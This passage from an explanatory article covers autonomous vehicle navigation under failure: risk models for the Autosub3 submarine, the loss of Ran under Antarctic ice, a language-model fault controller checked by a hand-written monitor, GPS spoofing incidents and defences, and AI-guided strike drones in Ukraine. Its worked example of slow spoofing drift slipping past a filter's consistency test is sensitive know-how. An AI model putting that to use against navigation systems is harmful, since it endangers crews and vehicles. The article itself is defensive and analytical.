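| Smaller set, sea ice | 180 km | 17% | 40% | 81% |
| Full set, no sea ice | 540 km | 20% | 53% | 86% |
| Full set, sea ice | 540 km | 23% | 64% | 96% |

Every estimate was far too high, so the team redesigned an actuator that had flooded on a long mission in 2006 and removed that mission's faults from the calculation. Removing them assumes that the redesign introduces no new fault. In trials off Norway in 2007, a rudder actuator of a new design overheated and seized on its first use, and the vehicle spent most of the mission circling at depth.

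The other change was to monitor the vehicle in open water before it went under the ice. In the optimistic model, the chance of survival fell by about 0.10 in the first 30 km and by only 0.02 in the next 70, so many dangerous faults show up early. If the crew monitors the vehicle for the first 30 km and calls it back if anything goes wrong, the chance of surviving the next 70 km is 0.88/0.90, or about 98%. The team calculated that 43 km of monitoring would bring the full set without sea ice within the director's limit. That calculation also assumed ten short, fault-free trial runs that Autosub3 had not yet made.

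In January 2009 the bay was unusually free of sea ice. Jenkins and colleagues report that each mission under the glacier began with five hours in open water (roughly 30 km at Autosub3's speed), during which the ship could send an abort signal. All contact ended about 5 km under the ice, and the ship left to work elsewhere until Autosub3 was due back.

The first three missions under the ice went well. On the fourth, Autosub3 hit the ice inside a large crevasse about 55 km in, after its collision avoidance failed. The impact damaged its nose, but it got out and reached the rendezvous point by itself. It had also found a ridge 300 m high on the seabed, which the scientists badly wanted to survey.

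Three of the centre's own specialists judged that such a collision had a 58% chance of ending in loss. The team added this to the model and estimated a risk of about 5% for each of two further missions, or 9% for both. Those figures look too low. The updated survival curve, S(r) = exp[−(r/3055)^0.5716] with *r* in kilometres, gives a 5% risk for a vehicle that has already covered 48 monitored kilometres and continues to a total of 100 km. But the plan was to cover about 100 km under the ice *after* the monitoring, which raises the risk on the same curve to about 8% per mission and 15% for both. The director might well have accepted that too, given the earlier limit of 20% for the full set.

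The director approved the missions, and both succeeded after a test run in open water. Over the campaign, Autosub3 travelled 510 km under the glacier in 94 hours. McPhail, Furlong and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV*, write that the team "breathed a collective sigh of relief" when the vehicle's range and bearing appeared on a laptop screen for the last time.

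The safe return is weak evidence of whether the model was right. A vehicle would survive four times in five if its chance of loss were 20%, almost half the time if it were 53%, and one time in seven even at the pessimists' 86%. The collision is more informative. The specialists estimated that Autosub3 was more likely than not to be lost that day, because of a hazard that no open-water trial could have revealed.

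### Optimists and pessimists

The table has two columns of estimates because the experts' answers fell into two groups. Some experts mostly gave low probabilities, while others gave a wider and higher range. Averaging all the answers would have hidden this split, so the team built two models. The groups differed between environments, and for shelf ice the optimistic model used the answers of only two of the eight experts.

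Some of the disagreement arose because experts interpreted the question differently. *On the Reliability of Experts’ Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* (Brito and Chang, 2018) gives the example of a vehicle that loses its internal network near a coast. Some experts imagined it washing up on a beach, and others smashing against rocks. Technical knowledge does not settle such differences, and Griffiths and Trembanis cite evidence that it does not reduce bias in people's probability estimates.

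According to Brito and Chang, the decisions to send Autosub3 to Antarctica in 2009 and 2013 relied on the optimistic model. They used Nereid-UI, an American vehicle for work under ice, to test which group of experts to trust. In 2012, before the vehicle's first dive, five experts judged 113 ways it could fail. The optimists' answers implied a 55% chance of losing the vehicle during 20 hours under ice, and the pessimists' implied 91%. Brito and Chang converted these to 18% and 45% for a five-hour mission and compared them with the vehicle's first 16 missions. The record differed significantly from the optimists' prediction but not from the pessimists'. They concluded that operators should use the pessimistic estimate for early missions in extreme environments.

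That advice is prudent, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. Nereid-UI dived again after each of its first 15 missions, so none of them ended in its loss. The pessimists' figure could match the record only if missions that had lesser problems or ended early counted as failures. Several of the 16 missions were half-hour tests of launch and recovery. The result suggests that pessimists are better at predicting trouble, which is useful, but it hardly tests their estimates of loss.

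Experts' time is also limited, and judgements made for one environment may not suit another. Brito and Griffiths (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for predicting risk of autonomous underwater vehicle loss*, propose a model that starts from the original judgements and adjusts them for the environment's effects on the vehicle and its support ship.

### Ran: no position and no cause

The University of Gothenburg's submarine Ran was a 7 m HUGIN vehicle from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, with a range of up to 300 km. In 2022 it travelled 1,075 km under the Dotson ice shelf in West Antarctica over 24 days of diving, although Wåhlin and colleagues count only half of this as successful in their slides. It mapped the underside of the ice and found terraces and teardrop-shaped hollows that were invisible from above.

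Ran followed a route that people had programmed in advance. Because the space under an ice shelf is often completely unknown, the team built up each survey in stages. They started outside the ice and near the seabed and ended close to the ice, using each stage to improve the map for the next.

In early 2024 the team returned to repeat the survey. They had completed only one dive under Dotson when Ran failed to appear at its rendezvous point on the expedition's last planned dive. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration dates this to the first weekend of February, while a later university announcement gives January. The ship turned back on its way home and searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones, but found nothing.

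In the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, expedition leader Anna Wåhlin said the team knew only that something unexpected had happened under the ice. She suspected that Ran had run into trouble and that something had then stopped it from getting out. The Autosub2 investigators knew where their vehicle was and could weigh an abort against a power failure as the cause. For Ran, a collision, a navigation error and a flooded connector would all have looked the same from the ship. Two years of experience under the same ice shelf did not help to distinguish them, because the log of the last dive is still on board Ran.

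Wåhlin had regarded such a loss as the likely end for Ran, and thought it better than leaving the vehicle unused in a garage. NASA similarly kept flying Ingenuity despite the risk of losing it. But the university needed both insurance money and a large donation to buy a replacement submarine.

The University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* says Ran II will have better navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies", but gives no details of how either will work. Both are sensible improvements for a vehicle that cannot contact its operators, but nobody knows what happened to Ran, so it is unclear whether they would have saved it. The university expected delivery in the winter of 2026/2027. On 13 November 2026, Evertiq's *Ny undervattensrobot ska kartlägga Antarktis glaciärer* reported that the university had "taken in" the new vehicle, which suggests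 that it has arrived but does not show that it is ready to work under ice.

### A language model at the helm

In *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) also try to improve decisions in an emergency. Autosub3's rules covered only situations that its engineers had foreseen. Chen and colleagues instead use a large language model to diagnose what has gone wrong and propose a new route. The language model is too slow to steer the vehicle, so a fast conventional controller keeps doing that in the meantime.

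A language model can produce a route that the damaged vehicle cannot follow. Before any command reaches the rudders, a separate hand-written program, similar to a runtime monitor, therefore checks that the route stays inside the permitted area, the speed is within limits, and the turns are wide enough for the steering that still works.

In a lake test with a faulty lower rudder, the system detected that the vehicle was straying from its path. It increased the turning radius from 4 m to 12 m and halved the speed to 1 knot, and the vehicle completed the mission. The system raised no false alarms when the rudder was working properly.

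Chen and colleagues present the method as a solution for vehicles that cannot communicate, but loss of communication was not one of the two conditions they compared on the lake. The new route passed all three checks at the first attempt, so the lake test did not show whether the checking program would stop a bad one. They tested cross-currents and a failure of the Doppler speed sensor only in simulation, although these are among the problems that matter most under an ice shelf, where the vehicle has to find its own way out.

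## False satellite signals: when position is wrong and not missing

Mission planners for Autosub3 and Ran knew in advance that the vehicles would have no satellite signal under the ice. Spoofing is harder to plan for because the receiver keeps reporting a position. Nothing triggers the software to hold, land or switch to another source, so the vehicle continues its task in the wrong place. According to Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a page from an aircraft equipment manual, false signals that capture a receiver only partly have effects much like jamming, but if they capture it fully and go undetected, the guidance stays misleading for as long as they last.

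The accident of the ferry Marco Polo involved no spoofing, but it is a thoroughly investigated example of a wrong position that looked right. On 22 October 2023 the ship was sailing to Karlshamn in Sweden on autopilot. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's report, *MARCO POLO* (2025), a GPS receiver fault cut off the position signal at 02:00. Alarms sounded during a change of watch, and the crew acknowledged them. The electronic chart then calculated the position by dead reckoning and showed the ship drifting two degrees to starboard, when it was drifting two to three degrees to port. At 17 knots, that difference takes a ship another 2 to 3 km off its displayed track every hour.

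The ferry passed on the wrong side of an island and hit a shoal at 05:13. The master looked at the chart, which showed the ship on its planned route, and ordered a new heading that led to another shoal eleven minutes later. An hour after that, he told the rescue centre that the ship was in water 30 m deep, although the centre's tracking showed it aground. He found the error only when the centre asked him to check a paper chart. The crew had other clues all night. A second GPS receiver was working when the first failed, and one radar labelled its position "Dead Reckoned" in a different colour. The investigators faulted the ship's loss-of-GPS procedures and the crew's reliance on a single method of navigation.

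### What a consistency test can catch

Without communications, no one ashore can check an estimator's position. Its main protection is to compare each new satellite reading with its own prediction and reject the reading if the difference is too large. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 3 m just before each reading, and the reading has one of 4 m. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5 m, so a limit of three standard deviations is 15 m. If the reported position suddenly jumps by 200 m, the estimator rejects it.

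Now suppose the reported position moves away from the truth by only 1 m with each reading. The gain *K* is 9/25, or 0.36, so each accepted reading moves the estimate 36% of the way from the prediction to the reading. The first reading is 1 m from the prediction, so it passes the test and shifts the estimate by 36 cm, and the next prediction starts from there. The gap between reading and prediction grows to about 2.8 m and stays there, because the estimate is by then also moving 1 m per reading. After 200 readings the reported position is 200 m wrong and the estimate about 198 m wrong, yet the gap has never come near the 15 m limit.

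A stricter limit would not solve this. With a limit of 5 m, the filter would still accept all of these readings, and it would also reject about a third of correct ones. The filter misses the false readings because it compares each reading with a prediction that earlier readings have already shifted. In a full-size filter, false readings can also distort the estimates of speed, tilt and sensor bias, and those errors remain for a while after the false signal ends.

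### White Sands, 2012

In June 2012, a team from the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to mislead a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) describes this as the first demonstration that an outsider could take control of a drone's GPS signals.

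*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a test on an unmodified Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about 1.5 m long and weighing about 4.5 kg. It was representative of the drones police forces used. A conventional Kalman filter combined GPS with motion sensors, a compass and an altimeter. The drone was hovering autonomously about 18 m up when the team began transmitting false GPS signals from a hilltop 620 m away. The signals indicated that the drone was moving, so its flight controller moved it in the opposite direction to compensate. The controller was working correctly, and no fallback behaviour started.

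The vertical part of the test showed that ignoring GPS height did not protect the drone from false signals. Its software took height readings only from the altimeter, but the filter still used vertical speed from the GPS receiver to predict the next height, so a false climb made the drone descend. AIN (2012) reports that the manual override stopped the descent about 3 m above the ground.

Shepard and colleagues controlled the drone only for short periods and kept a safety pilot ready throughout. They recommended requiring civil drones heavier than 18 pounds (8 kg) to pass four standard laboratory scenarios. In each scenario, the navigation system would have to either stay unaffected by the false signal or detect it. The rule would not have covered the Hornet Mini, which was too light. They also wanted drones to be able to fly without GPS, since a drone that detects a false signal still needs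 a way to navigate.

### Airliners: errors that outlast the interference

Airliners now meet false signals regularly, mostly near conflict zones, where armed forces use jamming and spoofing against each other. Lost signals are easier to count than false ones. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives 28.1 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2021 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The programme behind these figures was still developing a measure of spoofing in February 2026. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, a manager at Honeywell, which sells navigation equipment, says that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, had reported 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach, and that the true number could be 50 times higher.

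Boeing has more detailed data because its aircraft record the symptoms automatically. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues) examines flights by 777s and 787s between August 2025 and January 2026. About 28% of the affected flights only lost the signal, and on nearly 81% of those, both GPS receivers had fully recovered before landing. About 31% had a lost signal, a position error and a wrong date or time, and on those flights both receivers had recovered only 37% of the time.

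The gap suggests that false data do longer-lasting damage than missing data, though the comparison is imperfect. Boeing's "position error" group includes invalid readings as well as false ones. Flights that met interference late also had less time to recover, and the published figures do not adjust for this. IATA's data from about 370,000 flights likewise show that receivers often need more than 30 minutes to recover after interference, during which an airliner cruising at 800 km/h covers more than 400 km.

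The error spreads because many systems on an aircraft use the same receivers. The ground-proximity warning, for example, looks up the aircraft's position on a stored terrain map, so if the position is false, the map may show a mountain ahead where there is none. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin issued in July, lists false "PULL UP" alerts in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some crews responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. This can create a collision risk, and warnings about other aircraft have lower priority while a "PULL UP" alert is active. A wrong clock can also make an aircraft discard text messages from controllers. A false signal can therefore disrupt position, time, terrain warnings and controller messages together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

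Some of these errors appear only after the aircraft has left the affected area, and EASA warns of misleading positions during the approach. Crews get no alert that distinguishes jamming from spoofing, and the agency considers spoofing the greater risk because crews may take longer to notice it. A Delta pilot told KEYT that he feared pilots would stop trusting terrain warnings. That could be more dangerous than a false alarm, because the next warning might be real.

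Regulators have so far mostly issued advice. EASA did not consider the problem an unsafe condition that required mandatory action, though it left that possibility open. It recommended standard radio phrases, more training and keeping ground-based radio beacons in service. Boeing is seeking certification for new receiver software and for changes to the ground-proximity equipment, and is reviewing the design requirements of its systems that use GPS.

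At White Sands, the US Army seems to regard a missing signal as less dangerous than a false one. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash*, Todd Humphreys, who directs the laboratory behind the 2012 test, says the Army put powerful jammers around the edge of the range to drown out false test signals before they could mislead civil aircraft. But losing the signal can also be dangerous. In May 2026, a medical flight crashed on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the military was jamming GPS in the area. Humphreys thinks the aircraft probably encountered this protective jamming, but FlightSafety (2026) notes that the preliminary accident report does not establish how far jamming contributed to the crash.

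### Ships that pass on the error

A large ship usually has officers who can look out of the window, so a false position should be easier to catch at sea. But ships also broadcast their positions to each other through the automatic identification system (AIS), so a ship with a false position sends it to every receiver in range. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes stationary ships that appeared to move in circles. Humphreys thinks an experienced crew on a single ship might get through by eye, but the problem grows when surrounding ships also show up in the wrong places.

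The scale of the interference is clearly large but hard to state as one number. Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* (2026), from a company that sells ship-tracking data, estimates 978,000 jamming events in the first quarter of 2026, or nearly 11,000 a day, with 98% of them in the Middle East Gulf. JMIC (2026), an official advisory for merchant ships, counted more than 600 disruption events in 24 hours around the Strait of Hormuz in March. The two organisations must be counting different things, and neither figure shows how many ships received a false position and how many received none. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reports that about 1,100 ships were affected and that some appeared to be at airports and a nuclear power plant. Errors that absurd are easy to notice, but an error of half a mile in a shipping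 lane would be much more dangerous because it is harder to detect.

It is difficult to prove that a false position caused a particular accident. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Pole Star Global, a tracking company, concluded that false signals had given the crew an inaccurate position. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* says only that the ship may have been affected. The AIS track is good evidence that the broadcast position was false, but it cannot show what the officers were looking at or whether they checked the radar. No official investigation report seems to be public.

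### The tanker collision of June 2025

The tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided off the United Arab Emirates early on 17 June 2025, during fighting between Iran and Israel. Windward counted an average of 972 ships a day with GPS interference in the region between 15 and 18 June, so many people suspected that the interference was connected to the collision.

The UAE's energy ministry said that, according to preliminary information, one of the ships had made a "navigational misjudgment" (Aletihad, 2025). It did not link the collision to interference, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025). Shipping Australia (2025) reported that a technical investigation was under way with international bodies, but the investigation's final report does not seem to have been published.

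Outside analysts used tracking data to give the more detailed explanation. In Lloyd's List's *Tankers collide in Strait of Hormuz*, Richard Smale, a former deck officer, describes Front Eagle heading south at about 12 knots and closing on Adalynn, which was doing about 5 knots. Adalynn turned to port, perhaps without Front Eagle's crew noticing, and Front Eagle then turned to starboard into Adalynn's path. Smale thought a navigational error was more likely than interference, because officers in such a close encounter should rely mainly on radar and their own eyes. Front Eagle's owner also denied any connection with the conflict, but did so before any investigation had finished.

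The case for interference is based on timing and place. Front Eagle had experienced AIS interference on 15 June, more than 24 hours before the collision. The Maritime Executive's *24 Crewmembers Rescued After Tanker Collision in Gulf of Oman* (2025) also mentions conspicuous AIS spoofing earlier in the voyage. Neither report shows that a false position was on the bridge display when the officers decided to turn. Accounts even differ by about an hour on when the collision happened. Human error is the better-supported explanation, but the public evidence can't rule out that false data on a screen contributed to it.

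Later guidance from BIMCO, *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), tells crews in the strait to give priority to what they can see and what the radar shows. This advice applies whether or not this case is settled. An uncrewed vessel needs software that can follow the same advice.

### Defences and their gaps

The most natural defence is to compare the satellite position with an inertial one that satellite readings never adjust. Boeing's monitor does this, and also checks GPS height against air pressure and GPS time against a count that starts from the date and time recorded at the beginning of the flight. These hand-written rules with fixed limits are good at finding sudden shifts, but a reference recorded inside an affected area could be wrong from the start. The monitor only reports a problem and does not stop other systems from using the false data. Thomas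 and colleagues do not say how often it misses a false signal or raises a false alarm.

The inertial comparison works much better on an airliner than on a small drone. With the error assumed earlier for a cheap accelerometer, an unaided inertial estimate is 1,800 m wrong after ten minutes, so it can't be used to detect a satellite position that is 500 m wrong. Visual odometry stays useful for longer. If it drifts by 2% of the distance travelled, it is about 100 m out after 5 km, which is accurate enough to detect a satellite position that is wrong by 1 km but not one that is wrong by 50 m. Over bare ground, as on Ingenuity's last flight, visual odometry may fail altogether.

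Using several satellite systems together protects against a fault in one of them, but less well against a nearby transmitter. In October 2025, JMIC (2025) reported interference that affected equipment using GPS, Galileo and GLONASS. The interference affected chart displays, radar plotting, AIS and distress radios.

Other defences check the signal itself. A power meter can detect a false signal that is much too strong, but Shepard and colleagues warn that it will usually miss one only slightly stronger than the real signal. A receiver can also look for distortion where real and false signals overlap. Reflections from buildings produce similar distortion, especially when the receiver is moving, so this method risks false alarms.

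A receiver with several antennas can run a stronger test. By comparing what reaches each antenna, it can detect when signals all arrive from one direction, as they do from a single transmitter, instead of from all over the sky like real satellite signals. The extra antennas add hardware and cost, and a small drone has little room to space them apart. Some antenna systems can also reduce their sensitivity towards a source of interference. Boeing is investing in these for future aircraft, but the schedule depends on standards still in development.

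Authentication adds a digital signature to a satellite's signal so that a receiver can check that the signal is genuine. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues described GPS proposals that would have left five minutes between checks of each satellite's signal. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers 4.5 km in that time. They also noted that signatures need further checks to protect against some kinds of spoofing. A signature also cannot help a receiver find a real signal through jamming. Boeing says its next generation of receivers may include authentication.

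When a defence detects a false signal, the safest response is usually to treat the signal as missing. The vehicle can then use its ordinary fallback behaviour, as long as that behaviour does not need GNSS. It also needs a rule for when to start using the receiver again. Boeing's monitor reports a recovery only after every symptom has been absent for 20 minutes. A small drone's battery may not last that long, so the drone would probably have to finish its flight without satellite navigation.

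### Which alternative to use first

The Belfer Center's policy paper proposes using the alternatives to satellite navigation in a fixed order. The vehicle first matches camera images to a map, then uses the shape of the terrain, then magnetic readings, and finally its motion sensors alone. The software moves to the next source when confidence in the current one falls below a threshold.

The order runs from the most accurate source to the least. To show how it would work, the paper uses a browser-based simulation called loc8. The table gives its assumptions and the results of one simulated flight of about 25 km across Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea, under complete cloud cover.

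| Source | Assumed error | Assumed chance of a fix | Result at 44 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | About 6 m | Fails under cloud | 0 fixes |
| Terrain shape | Median 28 m | 0.78 | 31 fixes |
| Magnetic field | Median 95 m | 0.88 | 10 fixes |
| Motion sensors only | Grows without limit | – | 3 checkpoints without a fix |

The simulated vehicle got a fix at 93% of the checkpoints. The Belfer Center paper sets the chance of a fix from each source in advance, and these inputs largely determine the result. If terrain matching fails 22% of the time and magnetic matching fails 12% of the time, independently of each other, both fail 2.6% of the time. The inputs therefore imply a success rate of about 97%, and a single run could produce 93% by chance.

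The choice of route raises a bigger doubt. Pratas Atoll is mostly sea and low coral reef, and terrain matching works worst over such flat ground, yet it supplied 31 of the 41 fixes. On a real flight there, it might have supplied very few, and magnetic matching would still lack a detailed public map. The reported median error of 21 m is also hard to explain, because it is lower than the 28 m assumed for terrain matching, and the other ten fixes came from a less accurate source.

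The paper acknowledges much of this. It describes loc8 as a demonstration, not a flight test, and says its error figures should be treated as targets. Its main recommendation, that buyers should specify how a whole navigation system behaves as each part fails, does not depend on the simulation. The Prague team's flights at Erding are better evidence that matching the shape of the surroundings can work on a small drone, though only over about a kilometre and among buildings and trees.

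The simulation also leaves out spoofing, and a fixed sequence is a weak defence against it. A system that switches to the next source only when confidence is low will keep using one that reports a wrong position with high confidence. Running the sources in parallel and comparing them would make better use of the inaccurate ones. A magnetic fix with an error of 95 m is poorly suited to landing, but where a good enough map exists, it could show that a satellite position 2 km away is false.

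## Drones in Ukraine: on-board guidance after the link is jammed

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link that carries a pilot's commands to a small drone and its camera picture back. Both armies jam, which has made the war the largest use of on-board AI under deliberate interference. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones make 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

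Only some of these drones can guide themselves, and the public evidence on how well they do it is much poorer than for the Ingenuity helicopter or the Autosub3 submarine. Researchers published Ingenuity's position errors and Autosub3's faults. Armies keep such records secret, and most published figures on the drones come from people who make, buy or promote them.

### What the software does

Many of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles. Their on-board software usually does one of two limited jobs. It can hold the drone's height, speed and direction across a jammed area, so that the pilot can take over again on the other side. Or, after the pilot finds an object in the picture, confirms it and hands over control, the software can keep the object in view and fly the drone to it. Some drones also find their position by matching camera images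 to a stored map, according to a defence ministry statement in Інше ТВ's *Розумна зброя* (2026).

After the handover, the drone depends on a clear view instead of the radio link and the pilot's judgement. If it has to recognise objects, it also depends on training images that resemble the scene. Neural networks recognise the objects, but manufacturers disclose less about how much of the code for following and steering they wrote by hand. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes one product that combines a tracking algorithm, a flight-control algorithm and a neural network.

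A few drones choose their own targets. In March 2025 Bondar told Nover that "killer robots" were not in use in Ukraine, at least not yet (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). By May 2026 experts were telling the BBC that Ukraine's Hornet drones could identify and track vehicles by themselves after being launched towards an approximate area over 100 miles away (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Some Russian designs can also find, select and strike a target without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

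Ukraine's defence ministry says that a person makes the final choice of target. For a drone like the Hornet, this seems to mean that a person chooses the area and the kind of vehicle, because the vehicle it hits may not have been there at launch.

The number of guided drones has grown fast from a low base. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year. By the end of 2025 one company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), although drones under full human control were still far more common. In August 2026 the ministry counted more than 70 AI systems in use and over 200 companies making AI drones. It wants every front-line drone to have machine vision but did not say how many have it now.

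Many units have adopted a simpler way to avoid jamming, a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable. It has no radio link to jam, so the pilot can keep control to the end of the flight. In Ukraine's National Guard, at least, these drones are the main answer to jamming. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they make up 70% of the drones it uses, up from about a fifth.

### Where the 70–80% figure comes from

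On-board guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to Bondar's report. This is the most quoted figure in the field, and Breaking Defense (2025) repeated it on the day the report was published.

Nobody seems to have published a count behind the figure. Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, drew on dozens of interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers. CSIS supports the figure only by saying that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed it was correct. The report does not give the number of flights, the period or the units involved.

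A very similar number had already been published as a forecast. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator Brave1, said that most FPV units hit their target 30–50% of the time and new pilots as little as 10%. He predicted about 80% for drones operated by AI, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. That autumn, Reuters attributed the same prediction to an unnamed official in a story carried by The Christian Science Monitor. The 2025 interviewees may have based their figure on real results, but they could also have heard the forecast, so their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent counts would be.

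Bondar's report counts a strike as successful if it lands within what operators call a "reasonable radius". The drone would probably hit a tank or a trench, though not a chosen point on it. That is a sensible standard for large objects, but it is little help in judging how safe the strike is for anyone nearby.

It is also unclear which flights the percentage covers. The software usually takes over near the end of the flight, after the pilot has found and confirmed the target. Suppose pilots launch 100 drones, 40 fail on the way, and 75% of the remaining 60 hit. The success rate is then 75% per handover but only 45% per launch. The low figures for ordinary drones seem to be per mission, so comparing them with a per-handover figure would greatly exaggerate the software's benefit.

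The size of the improvement depends just as much on the starting point. Front-line operators interviewed by Bondar put the success rate at 10–15% for most FPV missions and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. The table shows how large a rise to 70–80% would be from each starting point.

| Success rate without guidance | Where the rate comes from | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low end of the headline range; new pilots in Makarchuk's account | 7 to 8 times |
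| 20% | High end of the headline range | 3.5 to 4 times |
| 30% | Low end for skilled pilots | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| 50% | High end for skilled pilots | 1.4 to 1.6 times |

The report's summary that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed" therefore fits only the 20% starting point. The report also says that a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine, but this mostly restates the hit rates and is not separate evidence for them. A 12% hit rate means about eight drones per hit on average, and a 75% hit rate means 1.3.

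The way commanders assign guided drones could raise or lower the success rate. If they give the drones to their best crews, or save them for clear days and large vehicles, the rate will rise even if the software makes no difference. But if they send them where ordinary drones have failed, the rate may fall. The New York Times describes an attack at the village of Borysivka in which the crew got the job only after Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones.

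Companies that sell guidance modules benefit from a high figure, and so do military offices that want money to buy them, though the CSIS report had no direct sponsor. A large improvement under heavy jamming is still quite plausible, because a pilot who has lost the picture can hardly hit anything. But 70–80% is best treated as an informed estimate for large objects in fairly good conditions, not a measured rate for the war.

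### Field reports and the first common test

The New York Times based its account on repeated visits to manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units over 18 months. At Borysivka, the drone lost contact with its crew as it descended but still hit the building they had chosen, which was a success by the "reasonable radius" standard. Another drone filmed the impact, but it was unclear whether anyone inside was hurt.

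The technicians who work with such drones were less enthusiastic than Bondar's interviewees. A captain who integrates new technology in the same brigade, and others in similar jobs, called the drones brittle, limited, and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts can be right, because a skilled pilot with a working link is much harder to outperform than one whose link has failed.

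The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale by June 2025. It cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and still considered it "raw". Guidance for the final approach normally worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances, but crews struggled to get small quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. A success rate calculated per handover to on-board guidance would leave out the drones lost before that point.

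Before 2026, each company mostly tested its own product in its own way. Shield AI, an American company, flew its reconnaissance aircraft in Ukraine with seven jammers operating at once. In the test that The New York Times watched, NORDA's drone chased a single car across open fields in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way.

In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced the first large drone test in which every company faced the same scenario (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly 2 km, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

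This is better evidence than interviews, because the organiser set the task and one company failed. But three attempts are too few to establish a success rate. A system that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time, and one that hits 75% of the time would pass 84% of the time. If all seven systems truly hit 60% of the time, at least six would pass in nearly a quarter of such contests. The result is therefore compatible with a hit rate of 70–80%, but also with a noticeably lower one. The ministry did not mention jamming, decoys, bad weather or other vehicles in view in its announcement.

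The ministry also reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but it doesn't give totals or the number of attempts. If 1,000 guided drones made 300 hits in one month and 10,000 made 3,000 in a later month, hits would rise tenfold while the success rate stayed at 30%. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* reports that the state agency contracted four times as many drones in 2026 as in the whole of 2025. The tenfold rise is good evidence that soldiers are using the guidance much more, but very little evidence that the guidance has improved.

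### How the guidance fails

The most troubling reported failure is a drone switching to the wrong object. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Tracking software typically searches each new image for the best match to the object in earlier images. If the object's appearance changes, something nearby may match better. The footage cannot show whether this happened. After a tracker switches objects, its output still looks good, as a spoofed receiver's does.

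Software can more easily detect that it has lost an object altogether. Moving objects are the hardest to track. The manufacturer cited by the institute said in May 2025 that guided drones had trouble following moving targets, and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 m. In the ministry's 2026 test, drones had to do both, and those from six companies succeeded at least twice. The 2025 criticism therefore no longer holds for the best products in good conditions, although the drones tested were fairly large and may have carried better cameras than the cheapest models.

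Fog, rain, snow and darkness make ordinary cameras less useful, and CSIS reports that dense towns confuse both sophisticated software and well-trained operators. Its evidence on decoys is inconsistent. The summary says AI counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, while a later chapter lists them among the main things that confuse recognition software. Both may be true, depending on whether the training data included that kind of decoy.

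People also still have to adapt and retrain the models for new or complex environments, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Ukrainian companies often train small models on small sets of images, because such models fit on cheap chips and are quick to update. These models are likely to work in a narrower range of conditions, since a small set of images covers fewer landscapes and seasons. Because the models are retrained often, a test result may soon describe a version that is no longer in use.

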